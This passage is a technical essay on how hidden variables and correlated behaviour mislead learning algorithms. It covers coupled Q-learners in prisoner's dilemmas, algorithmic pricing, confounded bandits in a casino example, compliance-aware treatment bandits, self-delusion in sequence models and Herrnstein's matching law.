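| 51–100 | 59% | 0.32 |
| 101–150 | 65% | 0.23 |
| 151–200 | 67% | 0.42 |

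The correlation between players in different pairs never exceeded 0.02, so a general trend in how people pressed the keys can't explain the figures. At a correlation of 0.42, pressing the cooperative key would have earned a player about 2 pence more on average than pressing the other key, although neither key affected that player's payment in the same round. The evidence for learning is modest, since a conventional analysis of the four blocks did not find a significant rise (p = .09), but a more sensitive time-series analysis did.

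The larger groups formed a ring, in which each player's choice set the next player's payoff. If players followed win-stay, lose-shift exactly, every group of four would reach full cooperation, whatever its first moves. A group of three would do so only if all its members started with the same move, and a group of six from only 4 of its 64 possible starts. In the experiment, groups of three and four cooperated about half the time throughout, and groups of six did not improve either.

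Colman and colleagues attribute the failure of the four-player groups to people's mistakes in applying the rule. After a single mistake, a pair returns to full cooperation within two rounds, but a ring of four can take four rounds, and another mistake is likely before then. They simulated players who at first broke the rule after 20% of good payoffs and 50% of bad ones, with both error rates halving over 200 rounds. In the last block, simulated pairs reached 67% cooperation and groups of four only 51%, close to the real results. The same error rates imply a correlation within pairs of about 0.15 in the first block and 0.39 in the last, which also fits the real results. But participants' error rate after bad payoffs stayed near 50%, so the simulation matches the overall trend better than individual choices.

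Three further experiments suggest that understanding the game is a separate way to reach cooperation. Telling participants that others might affect their payments did not help pairs or larger groups cooperate. Neither did raising the stakes to a gain of £1 or a loss of 50 pence in groups of three and four. When participants could talk every ten rounds, pairs reached 80% cooperation within 50 rounds, and two of the five groups of three apparently worked out the solution after the experimenter told them they were linked.

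### Drift alone is enough

Players' moves are correlated when their general tendencies rise and fall together, even if neither player reacts to the other's latest move.

Suppose two learners play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 0. In half of all periods, each cooperates with probability 0.9, and in the other half, with probability 0.1. Within a period, they choose independently. These cooperation rates are the same as in the earlier example with two games, so the correlation over all rounds is again 0.64.

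| | Average for cooperating | Average for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative periods | 4.50 | 6.60 |
| Uncooperative periods | 0.50 | 3.40 |
| All periods pooled | 4.10 | 3.72 |
| Interventional reward | 2.50 | 5.00 |

Cooperation again has the higher average only in the pooled record, but here the payoffs never change, so the error comes entirely from the partner's moves. With these payoffs, the drift reverses the ranking only if the cooperation rates vary over a range wider than about 13% to 87%.

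*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) constructs a similar case. Two programs each cooperate with probability 0.99 in even rounds and 0.51 in odd ones, choosing independently in each round. Their actions have a correlation of only 0.31, which is too weak to make cooperation average more than defection when the payoffs are 7, 5, 3 and 0. With payoffs of 10, 9, 1 and 0, however, cooperation would average 7.4 and defection 5.7.

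Forgetting old rewards protects a learner from this error only if it forgets at the same speed for both actions. Its averages then cover only the current period, in which defection does better. A learner that strongly prefers one action has few recent rewards from the other.

### How two value estimates become coupled

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) shows that such differences in speed can create the drift in the first place. It studies Q-learning, a widely used method. After each action, the learner moves its estimate for that action a fixed fraction of the way towards the new reward. The full rule also adds a discounted forecast of future reward. With probability ε the learner picks one of its two actions at random, and otherwise it takes the one with the higher estimate. It therefore takes the higher-estimate action with probability 1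 − ε/2 and the other with probability ε/2.

In their game, Alice and Bob have two dollars each and decide whether to invest them in a common pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and split equally between them, regardless of who invested. With g = 1.8, each ends up with 3.6 dollars if both invest and 2 if neither does. If only one invests, the investor ends up with 1.8 and the other with 3.8. Investing is the cooperative choice, since it costs the investor 0.2 dollars and gives the other player 1.8.

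Suppose ε is 0.1 and both learners currently prefer cooperation. Each cooperates in 95% of rounds and usually earns 3.6. In the other 5% it defects, usually earns 3.8, and raises its estimate for defection a little. Eventually one learner, say Alice, has a higher estimate for defection than for cooperation.

Alice now defects in 95% of rounds. Bob's reward for cooperating drops from 3.6 to 1.8, so his estimate for cooperation falls quickly and he starts defecting too. Both now earn 2 in most rounds. Their estimates for defection fall fast because they update them in 95% of rounds, while their estimates for cooperation, updated in only 5% of rounds, still largely reflect the time when the other player was cooperating. Before long, cooperation has the higher estimate for both players, and they return to it almost together.

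So each learner compares what cooperation earned in one period with what defection earned in another. Alice rarely finds out how badly cooperation does against a defector, because by the time she cooperates regularly, Bob is cooperating again.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. To analyse it, they replace the random jumps of the estimates with a smooth average path, which is accurate when the learners make many small updates. They prove that if Alice and Bob start with identical estimates, a cooperative resting state exists when

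ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g).

At that resting state the two estimates are equal, and the learners divide their time between preferring cooperation and preferring defection.

The threshold also follows from the rule that cooperation has the higher average reward when the correlation exceeds c/b, where the cost c is 2 − g and the benefit b is g. If the learners always prefer the same action, cooperation half the time and defection the other half, their cooperation rates alternate between 1 − ε/2 and ε/2, and the correlation between their actions is (1 − ε)². This exceeds (2 − g)/g exactly when ε is below the threshold. To rule out the cooperative state, the learners would have to explore in at least 18% of rounds for g = 1.2 and at least 67% for g = 1.8. Banchio and Mantegazza note that studies of Q-learning in games usually set ε at 10% or less.

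At g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1, Banchio and Mantegazza's formula implies that the learners prefer cooperation 99% of the time. Mutual defection is also a resting state, and the starting estimates determine which of the two outcomes the learners reach. When Alice and Bob start with different estimates, the system can behave chaotically. Banchio and Mantegazza report that its long-run averages are then similar, but they don't prove it.

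*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds related dynamics in the same kind of cost-and-benefit game. It maps how the estimates of two identical Q-learners move, and identifies a stretch of the line of equal estimates that attracts them from both sides. This doesn't guarantee lasting cooperation, because the learners may slide along the stretch and leave at the end. The paper's general claim is that such learners move from cooperation to defection unless some further mechanism prevents it.

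### Uneven and uniform learning rates

Banchio and Mantegazza extend the result to any prisoner's dilemma and to a broad class of learners, which treat all their actions alike except for how fast they update each one. Their theorem concerns two copies of the same learner that start with identical estimates and always take the action with the higher estimate. Each copy has four constant learning rates, one for each action when both copies prefer cooperation and one for each when both prefer defection. They prove that for an open set of these rates, there is a resting state where the two actions have equal estimates, and slightly different rates would not remove it. The theorem doesn't imply that all uneven rates have this effect, or that learners will reach the state from any given start.

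A second theorem gives a condition that prevents coupling. If a learner updates all its actions at the same rate, it learns the dominant strategy in any game where every player has one. The proof assumes that every combination of the other players' actions keeps some minimum probability in the long run, though this is unnecessary if the dominant action is strictly better in every case, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The learners don't need to start with identical estimates, and the other players can use any algorithm.

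Equal rates work because both estimates then reflect the other player's behaviour over the same rounds. With payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 0, defecting earns 2 or 3 points more than cooperating in every round. If each round has the same weight in both estimates, the estimate for defection must settle 2 to 3 points higher, however closely the players' moves match.

An ordinary learner takes its preferred action more often, so it updates its estimate of that action's value faster. It can equalise the rates by also updating its estimate for the action it did not take, using the reward that action would have earned against the other player's actual move. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that learners with such counterfactual updates always learn the dominant strategy. The learner must get those rewards from someone who reports them or from a correct model of the game. Baek and colleagues showed with their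 model that independent experiments alone are not enough.

Counterfactual information also speeds up learning in simulated price competition. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that most standard algorithms ended near the competitive price. Two sellers that were both shown the profit every possible price would have earned got there within 10,000 periods, while markets where no seller had this information took a median of 600,000. The guarantee is weaker in games without a dominant strategy. The study notes that learners that only do as well as the best fixed price in hindsight could still, in theory, sustain high prices.

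### Which bandit learners end in cooperation

Douglas and colleagues study bandit algorithms, which average each action's rewards over their whole history, in repeated prisoner's dilemmas without noise. They say two learners have learned to cooperate if, from some round on, each learner's average reward for cooperating stays above its average for defecting.

| How the learners explore | Do they learn to cooperate? | Main conditions |
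|---|---|---|
| Always at random in a fixed share of rounds | Never | Holds for ε-greedy, and for other rules if their choice probabilities settle down |
| At random, but less and less | Sometimes | Depends on payoffs, on how exploration ends and on chance |
| With no randomness | Always | Both run the same algorithm and try every action |

The first result seems to conflict with Banchio and Mantegazza, whose learners keep exploring and still cooperate most of the time. Part of the difference is that a Q-learner gives recent rewards more weight. The definitions of learning to cooperate also differ. Coupled Q-learners keep changing their preferred action, so Douglas and colleagues wouldn't count them as having learned to cooperate. In their proof, Douglas and colleagues work out where the averages would end up if each combination of preferences lasted indefinitely, and only mutual defection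 sustains itself. The proof doesn't establish how long two learners might switch back and forth before settling.

When randomness fades, a chance correlation can become permanent. Suppose each learner chooses at random for a fixed number of rounds and then commits to the action with the higher average reward. The random moves are independent, but in a short trial they may match by luck. The probability that both learners commit to cooperation falls exponentially with the length of the trial. For payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 0, Douglas and colleagues' approximation of this probability falls by a factor of about 4.6 for every ten extra rounds.

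If exploration fades gradually, exploring for longer doesn't reliably prevent cooperation. Early in the game, both learners typically come to prefer defection while still exploring. When one cooperates, the other does too only about a quarter of the time, so the average for cooperation is about R/4 if the payoff for cooperating alone is 0. As both defect more, the average for defection falls towards P. If P is less than R/4, cooperation eventually has the higher average for both, and by then they explore too little to discover their mistake. Cooperation is therefore likely in the game with a cooperation index of 0.9, where R is 19 and P is 1, but unlikely with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 0, where P is well above R/4.

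The result for learners without randomness generalises what Hansen and colleagues proved for two sellers using upper-confidence-bound algorithms. When Douglas and colleagues simulated 73,000 games between two learners with different exploration settings, 41% ended in cooperation. When one learner started up to 99 rounds before the other, the figure was 38%. Small changes in the settings could switch the outcome, with no obvious pattern.

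Timing within the game may matter even more. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) varied how often competing algorithms updated their prices at the same time. For algorithms that can't respond to past prices, high prices were very sensitive to asynchronous updates, and the study concludes that such prices are unlikely in many environments. A likely reason is that when a learner changes its price while its rival's stays fixed, its reward reflects the real effect of the change.

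### Real effects on the other learner

So far, we have treated the other player's move as a hidden variable that the learner's action does not change. This is true within a round, but the action also affects the other player's reward, and therefore what that player learns and does later. Part of the association between cooperating and doing well may therefore be a real, delayed effect of cooperating.

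Cooperating rewards the other player for whatever they have just done. In the minimal social situation, a partner who follows win-stay, lose-shift repeats their last action if the player cooperates and switches if the player defects. Cooperating therefore improves the player's next payoff if the partner has just cooperated, but worsens it if the partner has just defected.

Q-learners influence each other in the same way, but more gradually. In Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations, each update moves an estimate 5% of the way to the new reward. With g = 1.8, Alice's defection lowers Bob's reward by 1.8 and so lowers his estimate for the action he took by 0.09. If he was cooperating and his two estimates were close, he could switch to defecting, which would lower Alice's reward by 1.8 per round until he cooperated again. She would have gained only 0.2 by defecting. If Bob was already defecting,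 the same reduction of 0.09 would make him return to cooperation sooner.

The delayed effects of one move don't carry over to a permanent policy. If Alice's move were fixed permanently while Bob kept learning with ε = 0.1, Bob would learn to defect whichever move it was, because defection is his best reply to any constant behaviour. Alice would average 1.89 by always cooperating and 2.09 by always defecting, so she would still average 0.2 less by cooperating. But in the cooperative resting state she averages 3.51. Although her estimates of each action's effect are wrong, she does better by continuing to learn from them than she would with either fixed action.

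Correcting the estimates could therefore leave both players worse off. Counterfactual updates hold the other player's move fixed. Banchio and Mantegazza point out that learners using these updates value a single defection correctly but don't account for its effect on later rewards.

The delayed effect is stronger when learners remember the last round and can respond to it. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) studies two such learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In one stable outcome, both play win-stay, lose-shift, treating mutual cooperation as a win and mutual defection as a loss. If one player then defects, both defect in the next round and both cooperate in the one after. The defector gains T − R at once and loses R − P a round later. When exploration is rare, cooperation is stable if the learners value the next round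 enough for the loss to outweigh the gain. With T = 7, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 0, the gain and the loss are both 2, so any discounting of the future would make defection worthwhile.

Barfuss and Meylahn found that at most 40–50% of starting estimates led to this outcome when random fluctuations were averaged out. The fluctuations of ordinary learning raised the share to more than 80%. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) also studies learners that remember one round and keep exploring at a constant rate, and attributes their cooperation to the stability of such equilibria. Constant exploration doesn't rule out cooperation when learners can react to each other. In these cases, a high reward for cooperating can reflect the real effects of cooperation.

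### Separating influence from drift

Economists disagree about why pricing algorithms that remember past prices charge high prices. *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2021) argues that algorithms that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies, which reward high prices and punish cuts. *Less than meets the eye* (2024) argues that simultaneous experiments and slow learning produce both the high prices and the apparent punishments, and that neither causes the other.

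Comparing what a rival does after different moves does not establish whether the rival is responding to them. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) measures retaliation by how much a player's behaviour differs after another player has deviated and after it has cooperated. Its theory assumes fixed strategies. If the strategies drift, the measure can reflect that drift rather than retaliation. In the example with cooperation rates of 0.9 and 0.1, if each period lasts many rounds, the other player cooperates 82% of the time after the first player has cooperated and 18% of the time after it has defected. The measure would be 0.64, although neither player influences the other.

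A better test would pick a few rounds at random, set one learner's move in those rounds by a private coin flip, and then follow both players for some time. The learner should not update its estimates from these rounds, because updating would change its own later behaviour. If the players merely drift together, the other player will behave the same after a forced defection as after a forced cooperation. Any difference must be a delayed effect of the forced move.

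The analysis should separate rounds in which the other player was cooperating from rounds in which it was defecting. With a win-stay, lose-shift partner in the minimal social situation, the delayed effect has opposite signs in the two cases. If the partner cooperated half the time, the effects on the next round would cancel, and the player would wrongly appear to have no influence in a pooled comparison. The forced rounds must also be rare, because they act as extra exploration. In Banchio and Mantegazza's game with g = 1.2, randomising a fifth of all moves would destroy the coupling under study.

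Playing back a recording would show how much of the correlation depends on influence in both directions. The experimenter would record one learner's moves during a normal run, then have a new copy of its partner learn against the recording. The copy could still follow the drift in the recorded moves but couldn't affect them. If the correlation stayed about as strong, one learner following the other would be enough to explain it. If it fell sharply, the original correlation must have depended on each learner changing what the other did.

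## Hidden states that drive the learner's own inclinations

In prisoner's dilemmas, price competition and games between learning programs, average rewards misled the learner because another player's moves were correlated with its own. A learner acting alone can have the same problem if a hidden state affects both what it is inclined to do and what it earns. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015), give an example in which average rewards compare two actions correctly but conceal most of what the learner could gain.

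### The greedy casino

In one version of a casino example, from Bareinboim and colleagues' 2026 introduction to causal reinforcement learning, a gambler walks up to one of a pair of slot machines and can either play it or switch to the other. Only one of the two is blinking. Sober gamblers are shy and prefer the one that isn't blinking, while drunk gamblers prefer the one that is. None of them realises that drink and lights affect their choice. Half of the gamblers are drunk, and the machine they reach first is blinking half the time, whether they are drunk or sober.

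The casino has studied these habits. Its machines detect whether a gambler is drunk, and it sets the chances of winning as follows.

| Gambler | First machine reached | Inclined to play | Chance of winning on the first | Chance of winning on the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Quiet | First | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | Second | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | Quiet | Second | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | Blinking | First | 20% | 40% |

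The gambler is always inclined to play the worse machine. Gamblers who follow their inclination and play the first machine win 10% of the time if sober and 20% if drunk, for an average of 15%. The second machine also averages 15%.

The law requires a win rate of at least 30%. State inspectors check this by recruiting players at random and assigning each one a random machine. All four rows of the table then count equally for both machines, so the first machine's win rate is (10 + 50 + 40 + 20)/4 = 30%, and the second's is (50 + 10 + 20 + 40)/4 = 30%. The casino passes the inspection, although its ordinary customers win half as often as the law requires.

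### Why neither average helps

Each machine's average reward is 15 points below its interventional reward, because gamblers tend to play a machine when its chance of winning is low. The two errors cancel when the machines are compared, as they did for the doctor who gave each treatment mostly to the patients it suited. The gamblers' records correctly show that neither machine is better overall.

But for every gambler one machine is better, by 40 points if the gambler is sober and by 20 points if the gambler is drunk. These differences disappear in the overall comparison because sometimes the first machine is better and sometimes the second. Randomising gives the correct interventional rewards but ignores the gambler's inclination, which would have revealed the better machine.

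Standard bandit algorithms have the same difficulty. Bareinboim and colleagues tried four of them, including Thompson sampling. This algorithm keeps a range of plausible win rates for each machine, draws a value at random from each range and plays the machine with the highest draw. All four algorithms picked the better machine in about half the rounds. They would not improve with practice, because the two machines have the same overall win rate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the total loss of standard Thompson sampling in this example therefore grows linearly with the number of rounds.

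### Choosing with the inclination in view

Bareinboim and colleagues propose that the learner notice what it is about to do and treat that as information. If x is the action it is inclined to take, it should choose the action a with the highest value of

E[r(a,H) | inclination = x],

where r(a,H) is again the mean reward that action a would bring when the hidden variable is H. They call this the regret decision criterion.

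A gambler inclined to play the first machine is equally likely to be sober at a quiet machine or drunk at a blinking one. The chance of winning is therefore (10 + 20)/2 = 15% on the first machine and (50 + 40)/2 = 45% on the second. A gambler inclined to play the second machine has a 15% chance of winning on the second and a 45% chance on the first. Both would win three times as often by playing the machine they are not inclined to play.

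| Policy | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Follow the inclination | 15% |
| Always play the first machine, or always the second | 30% |
| Always play the blinking machine | 35% |
| Go against the inclination | 45% |
| Know the whole payout table and both hidden facts | 45% |

Going against the inclination works as well as knowing both whether the gambler is drunk and whether the first machine is blinking. The inclination narrows the possibilities to two rows of the table, and the same machine is better in both, so the gambler can choose it without knowing either fact. Knowing only one of the facts is less useful. Gamblers who noticed only the lights could reach 35%, and those who noticed only whether they were drunk would find both machines equally good, at 30%.

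A statistician could also work out the 45% from the two uninformative averages. Half of the inspectors' recruits would have played the first machine anyway, and these win on it 15% of the time, as ordinary gamblers do. If w is the win rate on the first machine among the other half, then

30% = 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × w,

so w = 45%. The records show how gamblers do when they follow their inclination, the trial shows how everyone does on average, and the difference reveals how they would do by going against it. This requires both sources of data, and it works only with two actions. If there were three machines, the trial would give one equation for each machine, with two unknown win rates in it.

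With more actions, the learner has to experiment separately for each inclination. It stops just before acting, notes what it was about to do, picks an action at random, and keeps a separate average for each pair of inclination and action. In the casino, it keeps four averages instead of two.

### The bandit simulations

Bareinboim and colleagues simulated 1,000 rounds of play in the casino and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with always playing the better machine. Standard Thompson sampling had an average regret of 150.5, about what one would expect from winning 30% of the time instead of 45%, a difference of 150 wins in 1,000 rounds. A version that kept separate estimates for each inclination had a regret of 11.0, and their own algorithm, causal Thompson sampling, had 0.9.

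Causal Thompson sampling had an advantage because it started with the win rates of gamblers who follow their inclination, so it only had to learn what happens when they don't. A reviewer for NIPS, a machine learning conference, asked in a published review of *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* why the version with separate estimates had not received the same data. The drop in regret from 11.0 to 0.9 may therefore be mostly due to the extra data, but the much larger drop from 150.5 to 11.0 came from using the inclination.

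The same reviewer argued that once the learner can observe its inclination, the problem is "just" a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees some relevant information before each choice. Bareinboim and colleagues replied that contextual methods can indeed solve it, and that conditioning on the inclination is the essence of their proposal. They claimed that their new contributions were distinguishing intended from executed actions and using that distinction to combine records with experiments.

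Their second simulation kept the gamblers' inclinations but changed the payouts, which produced a reversal.

| | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate if inclined to play the first | 40% | 60% |
| Win rate if inclined to play the second | 30% | 15% |
| Average reward when gamblers follow their inclination | 40% | 15% |
| Interventional reward | 35% | 37.5% |

In gamblers' records, the win rate is 25 percentage points higher on the first machine, but in a randomised trial it is 2.5 points higher on the second. Gamblers would win 35% of the time if they always played the first machine, 37.5% if they always played the second, and 45% if they went against their inclination. The trial removes the confounding, but most of the available improvement comes from choosing a machine based on each gambler's inclination. In this simulation, regret was 83.6 for standard Thompson sampling,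 13.4 with separate estimates for each inclination, and 4.7 for the causal version.

### What the rule assumes

The learner has to observe its inclination before it acts, which a reviewer thought was a strong assumption. Bareinboim and colleagues replied that one can interrupt an agent before it carries out its choice, which is easy enough with a program or a gambler walking towards a machine. The "tickle defence" in decision theory relies on similar self-observation.

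The interruption must also come at the same stage every time. Suppose a gambler feels drawn to the first machine, remembers the rule and decides on the second, but then treats this new intention as an inclination and reverses it. The gambler ends up back at the first machine, which is the worse one. Bareinboim and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 introduction that people change their minds while deliberating, and they define the inclination as the last choice reached before the interruption. A learner's averages for each inclination are reliable only while the process that forms its inclinations stays the same, and that process could change as the learner gets used to the rule.

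The inclination also has to carry information about the rewards. Suppose sober gamblers won 50% of the time on the first machine and 10% on the second, and drunk gamblers had the reverse rates, regardless of the lights. Half of the gamblers drawn to each machine would be drunk, so both machines would average 30% whichever one a gambler was drawn to. The hidden state would matter as much as before, and a gambler who noticed being drunk could still win half the time by playing the second machine. But there would be no confounding and nothing to learn from the inclination.

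The 2026 introduction proves that the best policy based on the inclination never earns less than the best policy that ignores it. The two are equally good if no hidden variable affects both the inclination and the reward. But the theorem concerns policies the learner already knows. A learner that divides its experience by an irrelevant inclination has less data for each estimate, so it takes longer to find the better action.

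The inclination can also belong to a person whom a program assists. In one of the introduction's examples, a shop manager responds to things that the inventory system can't observe, and the system earns most by doing the opposite of what the manager intends. A system that never asked the manager would earn less, because the manager's decisions, though bad, contain information that the system can't get any other way. Bareinboim and colleagues also study systems that may ask for human input only some of the time, such as a self-driving car that can consult its driver for at most 10% of a journey.

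### Patients who ignore advice

Sometimes the learner can neither observe an inclination in advance nor overrule it. Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi (2016), in *Compliance-Aware Bandits*, consider an algorithm that recommends treatments to patients, who then decide for themselves. They note that overruling a patient's or doctor's decision is often impossible or unethical. The algorithm observes afterwards which treatment the patient took and must decide which action to credit with the result.

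In one of their simulations, half of the patients are rich and always take the treatment, and half are poor and take it only if the algorithm recommends it. The treatment is harmful. It reduces the chance of a good outcome from 100% to 75% for rich patients, who are healthier to begin with, and from 50% to 25% for poor ones. If the algorithm recommends the treatment to half of its patients at random, it will record these averages:

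| What the algorithm credits | Treatment | No treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment that the patient took | 58.3% | 50% |
| Its own recommendation | 50% | 62.5% |
| Its recommendation, but only when the patient followed it | 50% | 50% |

Crediting each outcome to the treatment the patient took makes a harmful treatment look helpful, because all the rich patients took it. Counting only the patients who followed the advice leaves out the rich patients who took the treatment against advice, so the two options look equally good.

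Crediting the recommendation gives the right ranking because the algorithm chose its recommendations at random. The recommendation changes what half of the patients do, so the difference of 12.5 points is half of the treatment's real effect, and dividing it by one half gives the full 25 points. The recommendation is an instrument, like the random reminders in the prisoner's dilemma.

However, ignoring what patients did can waste information. If patients disregard advice for reasons unrelated to their health, and the treatment affects everyone in the same way, attributing each outcome to the treatment taken is accurate and helps the algorithm learn faster. Della Penna and colleagues therefore designed algorithms that run all three methods and learn which works best. They tested them on data from a stroke trial with 19,422 patients. For every 10,000 simulated patients, their two algorithms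 saved 8.9 and 9.2 more lives than random assignment, while the best algorithm that ignored compliance saved 7.9 more. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, so the advantage is uncertain.

In the stroke data, crediting outcomes to the treatment actually taken worked better than either of the new algorithms. Confounding there was apparently mild enough that the benefit of the extra information outweighed the error from confounding. But a learner has no way to detect in advance whether confounding is mild, and the same method fails completely in the example of the rich and poor patients.

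### Records of another agent's choices

A log of someone else's decisions can mislead a learner if that person saw something the log omits, like the road conditions missing from the driving records. An expert's log can be especially misleading because experts base their choices on details that affect the outcome.

Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, give the example of a physician who sees patients' ages but doesn't record them. The physician gives treatment A to the oldest fifth and treatment B to everyone else. For one value of their parameter, the youngest 40% of the population would recover with A, but only the youngest 30% with B.

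In a log of 100 patients, none of the 20 who received A recovered, while 30 of the 80 who received B did (37.5%). If all 100 had received A, 40% would have recovered, compared with 30% if all had received B. B therefore looks 37.5 points better in the log, although it is 10 points worse.

If a learner trusts the log and gives B to everyone, 30% of patients will recover, the same as under the physician, because the oldest patients don't recover with either treatment. As in the hospital that gave everyone the puncture, the unused treatment's average won't change. A's average is zero, so the learner will never have a reason to try it, and the overall recovery rate won't show that anything is wrong.

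Adding age to the log would not solve the problem by itself, because under the physician's strict rule, no age group has patients on both treatments. Suppose the physician departs from the rule at random for one patient in ten. The raw averages would still be badly wrong, at about 15% for A and 36% for B. But if the log included age, a learner could see that A cures 50% of the younger four fifths of patients, B cures 37.5% of them, and neither cures anyone in the oldest fifth. Weighting these rates by group size gives the correct averages of 40% for A and 30% for B. Small inconsistencies in an expert's decisions can therefore be very useful to a learner if the log also records what the expert saw.

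### Instruments and bounds for confounded logs

An instrument can help even if the log omits age. Suppose the clinic runs out of B on random days, and the physician then gives A to everyone. On normal days 30% of patients recover, and on days without B 40% do. The shortage changes treatment only for the younger 80% of patients and raises overall recovery by 10 points, so A is 10/0.8 = 12.5 points better than B for those younger patients.

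Even without an instrument or a record of age, the log bounds the interventional rewards. Treatment B cured 30 of the 80 patients who received it. If the other 20 had also received B, anywhere from none to all of them might have recovered, so B's interventional reward lies between 30% and 50%. Treatment A cured none of its 20 patients and might have cured anywhere from none to all of the other 80, so its interventional reward lies between 0% and 80%. Both ranges contain the true values, 30% and 40%, but they overlap, so they don't show which treatment is better.

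The ranges do show that A could be worth trying, which the raw averages hide. They can also rule out an action. If data from another clinic proved that a third treatment could cure at most 25% of patients, the learner could drop it without a trial, because B cures at least 30%. Park and Lee derive such bounds from data collected in other environments and use them to remove actions and restrict exploration. Their guarantee on the learner's regret holds only if the bounds are valid. If the other clinic's patients differed in some way that the model left out, the learner might drop the best treatment and never discover the mistake.

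Other recent methods combine datasets that would each be insufficient alone. Liao and colleagues report that Li and co-authors, in 2025, used an instrument available only in a second population, and that Gong and Zhang used bounds to speed up later experiments. Liao and colleagues' own method combines several data sources and uses "negative controls" as well as instruments and proxies. A negative control is a variable that shares the hidden cause but has no causal connection with the action or the reward. In the clinic, the number of grey hairs could serve as one, since it varies with age but the treatment doesn't affect it. The method works only under assumptions about causal structure and about how much information the instruments, proxies and negative controls carry.

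After estimating the interventional rewards, Liao and colleagues choose the policy with the best worst case within the remaining statistical uncertainty. This caution makes sense once the confounding has been accounted for, because more data then narrows the range for each policy. Applying the same rule directly to the bounds from the clinic's log would mean choosing B over A, because B's worst case is 30% and A's is zero. A larger log would not change that, because the ranges come from missing information about age, not from having too few patients.

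### Models that treat their own actions as evidence

A model can predict an expert's behaviour perfectly and still go wrong when it acts in the expert's place. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A sequence model, which predicts each item in a series from the items before it, learns from records that show only which box the expert opened and what was inside.

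The model correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. When the model has to choose a box itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks one at random. If it then predicts the contents in the usual way, by conditioning on everything that has happened so far, it treats its own pick as if the expert had made it. It therefore predicts the prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

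The average reward for each box is the full prize, while the interventional reward is half the prize. Ortega and colleagues nevertheless distinguish self-delusion from the usual problem of confounded observations. The model's predictions about the expert are correct, and even a perfect model of the expert and the boxes would go wrong if it used its own action as evidence of what the expert knew. Treating the action as an intervention fixes this, because the model's probabilities for the prize's location then stay the same until it observes what is in the box.

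The error can build up over a series of choices. Suppose the same box is better throughout, giving a prize 60% of the time while the other gives one 40% of the time, and the expert picks the better box nine times in ten. The model picks the first box at random and finds a frog. If it treats its pick as an intervention, the frog lowers its belief that the first box is better from 50% to 40%. If it treats the pick as the expert's, the pick raises that belief to 90%, and the frog lowers it only to about 86%. The model will then probably choose the first box again and count that choice as further evidence. Each pick multiplies the odds in favour of the box by 9, while each frog divides them by only 1.5, so the model may keep choosing that box however many frogs it finds.

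Ortega and colleagues open their paper with an imagined chatbot that has the same problem. It tells a customer that cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the correction that the menu has tacos instead, and then goes back to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again. The chatbot treats its own earlier statement as evidence about the menu, as if someone who knew the menu had made it.

A model that treats its past actions as interventions and updates only on their results behaves like Thompson sampling. It samples a guess about the hidden state from its current beliefs, then does what the expert would do if that guess were right. Ortega and colleagues report that such a policy converges to the expert's under broad conditions. They also show that training can teach a model to distinguish data it should condition on from actions it should treat as interventions, by using factual error signals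 for the data and counterfactual ones for the actions. Ordinary bandit learners don't need this training because their models treat an action as something to set rather than predict.

Asking a model for actions that go with a good result can cause a similar error. Suppose a mountain road takes 20 minutes when it is clear and two hours when there is snow, while the motorway always takes 40 minutes. A model with records of trips on both roads will predict that drivers who arrive in 20 minutes take the mountain road, however often it snows. Using that prediction as a plan assumes that the road is clear. Ortega and colleagues say this is why planning by conditioning on a goal does not work in general. The error is smaller if the model's observations reveal the hidden state, for example if they include the weather.

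Treating actions as interventions corrects the model's beliefs but doesn't give it the expert's knowledge. In the example of the prize and the frog, an imitator that can't see where the prize is finds it at most half the time, while the expert always finds it. Bareinboim and colleagues' 2026 introduction gives a complete test, based on the causal diagram, for whether an imitator can match an expert by copying the expert's recorded behaviour.

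## Payoffs that depend on the learner's own past choices

The casino's machines paid the same whatever a gambler had played before, but many rewards depend on the learner's past choices. In *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993) imagine someone who lives on hamburger and caviar, both free. Hamburger always gives the same pleasure, but the more caviar the person has eaten recently, the less pleasure it gives. They call such effects of a person's choices on their own later rewards "internalities", by analogy with externalities, which affect other people.

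If a learner keeps one average reward for each action, its own recent history is a hidden variable. The learner partly determines this variable, unlike the size of a kidney stone, because every choice becomes part of the history that affects the next reward.

### The matching law and melioration

The psychologist Richard Herrnstein formulated the matching law in 1961, after experiments with pigeons that could peck at two keys. Under this law, an animal divides its choices between options in proportion to the rewards it has received from them. If 70% of a pigeon's food has come from the left key, about 70% of its pecks will have gone there. With N for the number of choices of an option and I for the total reward from it, the law is

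N₁/(N₁ + N₂) = I₁/(I₁ + I₂).

An option's average reward is I/N, so the law holds exactly when both options have the same average reward, or when the animal uses only one of them.

The averages can become equal because Herrnstein's keys delivered food on a "variable-interval" schedule. Food becomes available at a key after a random time and stays available until the pigeon pecks that key. A key that the pigeon hasn't pecked for a while is therefore more likely to produce food, and a key's average falls as the pigeon uses it more.

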